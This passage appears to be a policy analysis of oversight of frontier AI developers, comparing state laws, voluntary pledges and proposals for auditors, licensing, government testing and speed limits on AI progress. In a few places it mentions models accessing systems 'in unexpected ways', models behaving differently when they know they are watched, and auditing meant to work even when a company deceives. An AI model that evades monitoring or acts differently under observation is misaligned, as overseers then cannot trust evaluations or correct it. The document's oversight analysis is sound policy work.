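Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. The version the legislature passed that June would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Amendments agreed with the governor and enacted in 2026 made the Act follow SB 53 closely instead, and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

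The amended Act treats outside evaluation much as California's law does. Large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. An early draft of the bill required a yearly independent audit, but the final law does not. New York also adds an office within its financial regulator to oversee developers. The office may eventually build more expertise than a state attorney general usually has.

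The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody could have broken it by December 2026. Congress may override state AI laws. Duball notes that Congress has tried before, though it has not agreed on federal rules to replace them.

### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, set up internal controls and teams, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have an independent board committee review the results. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

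Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse. Duball points out that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which usually pursues companies for deceiving the public about their practices. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that the accord was "a start".

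The accord does not define who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it sets no qualifications, no test of independence and no rules on conflicts of interest. One company could therefore commission a thorough investigation and another a quick check of a few controls, and both could claim to have kept their promise. A firm might even assess controls it had helped design. Desai's company sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter requirements for accredited auditors, but the accord does lack these rules. Accenture could presumably audit Anthropic under the accord despite having a large business interest in Claude.

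Desai proposes minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their commercial ties before work begins, and independent checks on their quality. She also points out that model testers and traditional auditors have different skills. A team that can break a model's safeguards may not know how to examine a company's internal controls, and an accounting firm may have the opposite problem. A common standard could draw on AEF-1, which Charnock and colleagues cite. It sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, including sufficient technical access.

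The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the government's AI task force agreed some with the six companies, whose list now names SpaceX, xAI's parent company. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor, set up its own model safety team, and say when it will introduce technical safety controls |
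| End of January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for these controls, and try to have an independent board committee meet to check whether it is keeping to the accord |

The companies have to hire auditors a month before the standards for the controls are due, and each company will apparently write its own standards. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a board committee that meets in January may have no audit to discuss. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that models do not access technical systems "in unexpected ways". This phrase describes the Hugging Face attack well, but an auditor would need a more precise test.

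In the December statement, the companies agreed to "hire" an auditor. METR does not take payment from developers, so it is unclear whether it would qualify. Anthropic might count METR's embedded team anyway, or it might name Accenture as its auditor.

The accord could still have some legal effect through California's SB 53. If a signatory covered by that law includes its promise to use an outside auditor in its published framework, the state's attorney general can penalise it for breaking the promise. The risk of a penalty is much lower for a signatory that leaves the promise out.

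### The Paris Call

Companies have also made international pledges of outside testing. Charnock and colleagues note that the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, a set of voluntary pledges by developers, include external evaluations. On 9 November 2026, six countries (including France and Canada) and ten companies (including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported the signing in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

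The Call's signatories promise to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and a developer can decide that testing is not appropriate. By contrast, a signatory to the EU Code may skip outside evaluation only if one of two exceptions applies, and it must report its reason to the AI Office.

Google and Meta signed the White House accord but not the Paris Call, and Microsoft did the reverse. The United States and China did not sign either. The alerts could prove more useful than the promise of testing if the companies pass them on to evaluators, because an evaluator that learns of an incident at one company can look for the same behaviour in another's models.

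### Duties and powers compared

The table separates what each instrument requires of a developer from what an outside evaluator gains, as of December 2026.

| Instrument | Who must act | Is outside evaluation required? | What the evaluator gains | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute's agreements | Developers that agree to take part | No | Whatever access the developer grants | None |
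| CAISI's agreements and the June 2026 order | Developers that agree to take part | No | Early access by agreement, with no power to block a launch | None |
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk | No, unless the Commission decides to evaluate a model | The Commission can demand access for itself and experts it appoints | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can also order a recall |
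| EU Code of Practice | Signatories | Yes, with two exceptions | A promise of "appropriate" access, and of no retaliation for publishing after release | None of its own, but the Act's fines apply if the provider breaches the Act |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | No, only disclosure of outsiders' involvement | Nothing | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | No, only disclosure of outsiders' involvement | Nothing | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
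| White House accord | Six signatory companies | Promised, with no definition of an auditor | Nothing | None |
| Paris Call | Ten signatory companies and six countries | Promised "where appropriate" | Nothing | None |

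## Proposals to give evaluators formal authority

An evaluator gains formal authority when the law guarantees its access or requires someone to act on its findings. Such a law must specify who appoints the evaluator, who pays it, what it can demand to see, what it may publish, which findings require action, and who must act. Most proposals specify only some of these.

The most detailed proposals are American, and Congress had enacted none of them by December 2026. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation has largely stalled, with Republicans following President Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation. His AI adviser, David Sacks, treated September's White House accord as the solution, but Basu (2026) points out in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord refers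 vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and their leaders want a bill, though Trump could veto it. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill the present Congress has not passed by 3 January.

### Embedded evaluators and bank supervisors

In September 2026, Amodei promised outside evaluators employee-like access to Anthropic and called on governments to require the same of other frontier developers. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models and how the finished models behave. Amodei wants AI companies to slow down and considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying that they do.

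Amodei cited bank supervision as a precedent. Federal examiners work inside the largest American banks, and a bank cannot refuse them entry or withhold its books. Their agency can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it or remove its executives. National banks fund their main supervisor through compulsory fees but cannot choose their examiners.

METR's team at Anthropic may see as much of the company as an examiner sees of a bank, but it has none of an examiner's powers. An examiner's access and influence both come from the government agency behind it. A law requiring developers to admit evaluators would provide the access, but to provide the influence it would also have to name an agency that can act on their findings.

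METR, however, has more freedom to publish than a bank examiner does. American law keeps examiners' findings confidential, and the bank may not publish them either. METR can publish its conclusions and tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified. If Congress modelled AI oversight closely on bank supervision, the public might learn less about AI developers than it does now.

An agency may also fail to use its powers. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve concluded in a review that its supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly. Regulators can rotate examiners to keep them from growing too close to a bank's staff, but the examiners' superiors may still not want to confront an important firm. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring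 the agency to respond publicly to each serious finding within a fixed time, as the Secretary of Transportation must respond to air accident investigators.

### Audits with graded levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, leads AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes auditing of frontier AI. In January 2026, he and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how deeply auditors look and how far they have to trust the company. At the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, AAL-4, they check the company continuously, using methods meant to work even if it tries to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues want every frontier developer to meet at least AAL-1, and the most advanced ones to reach AAL-2 soon. The audits would also cover internal use of models, information security and how a company makes safety decisions.

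Readers could use the levels to judge how far to rely on an audit, which they cannot do from the phrase "external testing" in a system card. The levels do not by themselves force anyone to commission an audit or act on unfavourable findings. An insurer could require an AAL-2 audit before covering a developer, or a legislature could write the requirement into law.

Financial audit is a precedent for such a requirement. An American company cannot sell shares to the public without audited accounts. It can dismiss its auditor, but it must hire another, announce the change within four business days, and disclose any recent disagreement with the old one. METR let participants leave its 2026 pilot without any announcement, which a similar rule for AI would have prevented.

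The history of financial audit also suggests that legal requirements need not wait for AI evaluation to mature, as some people think they should. Congress began requiring audited accounts in 1933 and 1934, but the accounting profession's first standing committee on the subject did not start issuing bulletins until 1939. The early audits were often poor. In 1938 it emerged that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had listed millions of dollars of inventory that did not exist, and that its auditors had never gone to look. The profession then made checking inventory a standard part of an audit.

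Sixty years later, auditors failed again at the energy company Enron. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from consulting for Enron in 2000 than from auditing it. In 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and created a board to inspect the auditors. In 2024 the board's inspectors found that auditors had lacked enough evidence for their opinion in 39% of the audits reviewed, down from 46% a year earlier. The board deliberately inspects many risky audits, so the typical audit is probably better. Financial audit has succeeded in making company accounts far more reliable for investors than they would be without it, but this took decades and several scandals.

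There are few AI evaluators, and they may not have decades to develop. Brundage and colleagues recognise that the number of auditors must grow very quickly without a loss of quality, and that audits could otherwise become box-ticking. A legal requirement for audits would create demand and attract money, as Accenture's plans already suggest. It would also attract firms that can win contracts but test models poorly, so somebody would have to inspect the auditors from the start. The requirement could apply first to the few developers whose models pose the greatest risk.

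### Licensed private verifiers

California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have had the attorney general license private organisations to set safety standards for AI models and certify models that met them. Developers could choose whether to seek certification. If someone later sued a certified developer over an injury or damage to property, the court would start by presuming that the developer had taken reasonable care.

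A later version called the private bodies "independent verification organizations" and would have had a new state commission license them. Neither version became law. The nonprofit Fathom is the best-known supporter of the approach, which is attractive because private bodies can hire specialists and can revise their standards faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

Credit rating is a discouraging precedent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and could take their business to a more generous agency. Regulators had also written the ratings into their rules, for example by letting banks hold less capital against highly rated securities. An agency's approval was therefore valuable even if its analysis was bad. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated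 AAA in 2006 were later downgraded.

Under SB 813, too, developers would have picked their own verifiers, and the certificates would have had legal value. The state could have revoked a lax verifier's licence, which is a real safeguard, since the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had little power over rating agencies until a 2006 law. But the state would first have had to notice that the verifier was lax. Mortgage defaults eventually exposed the bad ratings. If a developer is wrongly certified as able to control its models, there may be no comparable evidence until something goes badly wrong.

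Amodei's position on liability would rule out this kind of bargain. He writes, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with, that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability". He also rejects the view that liability is enough by itself. A developer should pay for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care, but a lawsuit comes after the harm, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

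### Compulsory government testing

In September 2025 US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced models would have to take part and, on request, hand over material such as source code, training data and model weights. Anyone who deployed an advanced model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

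The bill would give evaluators much stronger access than any arrangement METR has had, because the developer could not negotiate the scope. It had not become law by December 2026. Despite its tough penalties, the bill would require the developer only to take part in the tests and supply the information, not to pass, so a company could cooperate fully, receive an alarming report and still release the model. The department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which might include a power to refuse permission.

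If Congress added such a power, delay would become a serious objection. METR published its judgment on Anthropic's July models 16 weeks after the date that Anthropic's risk report covered. Anthropic released new models on 1 September, on 22 September and in November. If each had needed a review of that length, the third model would have come up for review before the first review ended.

American merger law offers one way to limit the delay. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and normally wait 30 days, and the government can extend the wait by asking for more information. Testers could likewise clear minor updates quickly and spend longer on large jumps in ability. But an understaffed agency would approve models only because its time had run out.

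Handing model weights to a government also creates another place they could be stolen from. The bill's supporters can reply that the Department of Energy has long experience keeping nuclear secrets. Testers usually wouldn't need a copy, since they could run their experiments on the developer's servers, as Charnock and colleagues suggest for private evaluators.

### A regulator modelled on aviation

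Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, called for binding regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. According to The Decoder, the proposal would require qualified third parties to test models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

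Anthropic (2026) published a detailed version the same month, written mainly for the US federal government. The company admitted that frontier AI evaluation is a young discipline and that it was more confident about some recommendations than others. The proposal would require developers to publish regular risk reports, which goes beyond what California and New York require. Quartz (2026) reports that fines would depend on a company's global annual revenue and rise with repeated violations.

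This plan addresses the main gap in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, because a bad enough result could keep a model off the market. Its weakness is that it may let developers choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the plan that shares its title with Amodei's essay, recommends that developers "engage at least one qualified independent evaluator". A developer that makes the choice itself can look for a lenient evaluator, as the bond issuers did. The word "qualified" helps only if the agency enforces a demanding definition. The plan would be better if the agency assigned the evaluator.

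OpenAI had published its own framework eight days before Anthropic. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises it for specifying federal preemption, which stops states from making their own rules, in much more detail than the measurement methods, the danger thresholds or the organisations that would carry out assessments. The rest of the system depends on those missing parts. If Congress passed the preemption first and the parts took years to build, developers would face less regulation in the meantime than before.

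Under Anthropic's June plan, federal law would have displaced state law only on the specific safety functions it covered, and only if it was at least as rigorous as the company's proposal. By 30 November Amodei had gone further, writing that a federal law should mainly be a floor that states are free to exceed in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees, and would allow at most a very narrow exception.

People who doubt that evaluation is ready for this role have good evidence. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found many questions about both the science and the evaluators' independence. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes how hard it is to work out how a model that knows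 it is being watched would behave elsewhere. Aircraft inspectors do not face this problem. A government certificate based on such tests could make people trust a dangerous model more than they would trust an untested one.

The reply is that developers already use the same immature tests to decide whether to release a model, and they have a commercial interest in the answer. An agency can also enforce some duties without reliable danger thresholds, by checking whether a developer gave evaluators the promised access, reported incidents and described its own test results accurately. Where a judgement does depend on those thresholds, the agency could publish each evaluator's doubts with the result and avoid calling any model safe.

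### Speed limits and temporary halts

Amodei set out five principles for legislation on 30 November: risk assessment requirements, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier of AI. The first three resemble the June plan with embedded evaluators added. The last two would restrict how fast a company develops AI, which matters because an agency that can only block releases has no power over a model that a company keeps for its own research. White says the speed limit is meant to ensure that humans stay in the loop of AI development.

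*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a country or worldwide. The group had earlier imagined international coordination coming before serious domestic regulation, but now suggests that it may be good to start with US regulation, which could begin without waiting for a treaty with China.

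A legal limit would slow down every American developer together, whereas a company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its competitors. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

Formal authority for evaluators would not bind Chinese developers, which is the usual argument against slowing down. Amodei shares the worry about authoritarian states building powerful AI first. His answer, as Mowshowitz summarises it, is that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and can restrain China in other ways. To restrain China, Amodei supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, none of which is about evaluators. His argument is weaker if Chinese companies are only a few months behind, since a long halt could then use up the lead.

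Any speed limit on AI progress would give evaluators a central role. Nobody outside a company can see how fast its unreleased models are improving, so the government would need evaluators inside the company to enforce the limit. Those evaluators would have to measure the rate of improvement, which METR could estimate only to within a wide range, even with excellent access.

### One finding under three regimes

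The table compares METR's present position at Anthropic with bank supervision and the two American bills.

| | METR at Anthropic | US bank supervision | SB 813, as introduced | Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the evaluator? | Anthropic | The government | The developer, from a licensed list | The government |
| Who pays? | METR's donors | Banks, through compulsory fees | Presumably the developer | The government |
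| What access does the law guarantee? | None | Full access to the bank's records | None, though a verifier can refuse a certificate | Code, training data and weights on request |
| What can the public read? | METR's findings, less redactions | Very little | Combined results in a yearly report | Whatever the department releases |
| What triggers action? | Nothing | Unsafe practices or broken rules | Failing the verifier's standards | Refusing to take part |
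| Who acts? | Anthropic, if it chooses | The regulator | The verifier, by withdrawing the certificate | The government, through fines |

On 5 November, METR judged that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold of a twofold speedup from AI. This is a good test case for these proposals. Under the present rules, METR published its judgment without much of the evidence behind it, and Anthropic decided what to do.

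**A licensed verifier under SB 813.** Suppose the verifier's standards required stronger safeguards once a company crossed the threshold. The verifier would give Anthropic time to add them and could withdraw the company's certificate if it did not. Anthropic would then lose its advantage in future lawsuits over injuries or damage. But faster research inside the company has not injured anyone, so nobody would have grounds to sue, and losing the advantage might never cost Anthropic anything. Anthropic could also apply to a different verifier. The public would probably see the finding only within the combined results of a yearly report, if at all.

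The **Hawley–Blumenthal bill** would let the Department of Energy demand the evidence that Anthropic redacted, and government scientists could check whether they agreed with METR. This would be a large improvement, since even a parliamentary committee cannot see the evidence now. But if Anthropic cooperated, the finding itself would not trigger a penalty. Because the bill's ban applies to deploying models in interstate or foreign commerce, it probably would not stop Anthropic from using an unreleased model to speed up its own research, which was the subject of the finding. The most likely next step would be a report to Congress.

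**A legal speed limit.** Suppose Congress adopted Amodei's fourth principle and set the limit at the same factor of two. The outcome would then depend on who has to prove what. METR's main estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the uncertainty follows roughly a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there was about a 40% chance that the true figure was above 2. (The interval leaves out some important sources of error, so this is only an illustration.)

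If the regulator had to show that a breach was more likely than not, a 40% chance would not be enough and Anthropic could carry on. If Anthropic had to show that it was probably below the limit, it would succeed, because the chance of that is 60%. But if it had to show this with 95% confidence, as a cautious regulator might demand, it would fail by a wide margin. The regulator could then order a temporary halt while Anthropic and the evaluators gathered better evidence. Aircraft makers similarly have to show that a new design is safe before they can sell it.

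A halt on this evidence would be expensive, and Anthropic might well turn out never to have crossed the limit. Waiting for proof could be worse if progress kept speeding up in the meantime. A regulator could take an intermediate step, such as requiring more staff to monitor AI agents or limiting the agents' computing power until the next assessment. Anthropic could no longer settle the matter by saying "roughly two", and the dispute over how to measure the pace of research would probably move to the courts.

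### Reforms that need no licensing

A legislature could improve evaluation without creating a regulator or deciding how fast AI should develop.

**Legal protection for good-faith testers.** Independent researchers who attack a public model to find its flaws may break the developer's terms of use, and sometimes risk prosecution under computer crime laws. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account, and it is unclear whether it covers testing a chatbot for dangerous advice rather than security holes.

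A law could protect researchers who avoid private data, cause no damage and give the developer time to fix a serious flaw before publishing it. It would not protect anyone who used the flaw to steal data or sold it to others, even if they claimed to be a researcher. The reform would not give anyone access to an unreleased model, but it would cost the government almost nothing and would help researchers who have no contract offer from a developer.

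**Pooled funding and assigned evaluators.** Stanciuc reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly because no pooled or government funding exists yet. A compulsory levy could fill that gap. The board that inspects American auditors gets most of its money from compulsory fees on listed companies and brokers. A 0.1% levy on the revenue of a developer that takes in $50 billion a year would raise $50 million a year, ten times what METR thought any one of its main lines of work could use well in 2026.

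An independent body could choose the evaluators. In Gujarat, auditors became much more honest when they were chosen this way, paid centrally and checked for accuracy. The body could draw lots among the specialists in each field. In a field with only two or three competent groups, the draw would change little at first, but steady funding would give new groups a reason to form.

Legislators could give evaluators a right to report to a regulator in confidence. An evaluator's contract may forbid it from telling anyone outside the company about an alarming finding. A law could make such a contract unenforceable to the extent that it stops the evaluator from warning a public body.

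American financial auditors already have a duty of this kind. If an auditor finds a serious illegal act and the managers do not deal with it, the auditor reports to the company's board. The board then has one business day to inform the SEC. If the board does not, the auditor must send its report to the SEC by the end of the next business day, even if the auditor resigns. Investors cannot sue the auditor over the report's contents.

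A version for AI could give METR the right to send its redacted evidence to CAISI or the EU's AI Office after raising the problem with the developer. The developer's competitors would not see the evidence, which would address Anthropic's stated reason for the November redactions. Developers could still object that any recipient might leak it, and they might show evaluators less if the government could end up seeing it. The second problem is harder to solve because, as long as access is voluntary, a nervous company can avoid the procedure by not inviting the evaluator back. The right to report would therefore be most useful where the law also guarantees access.
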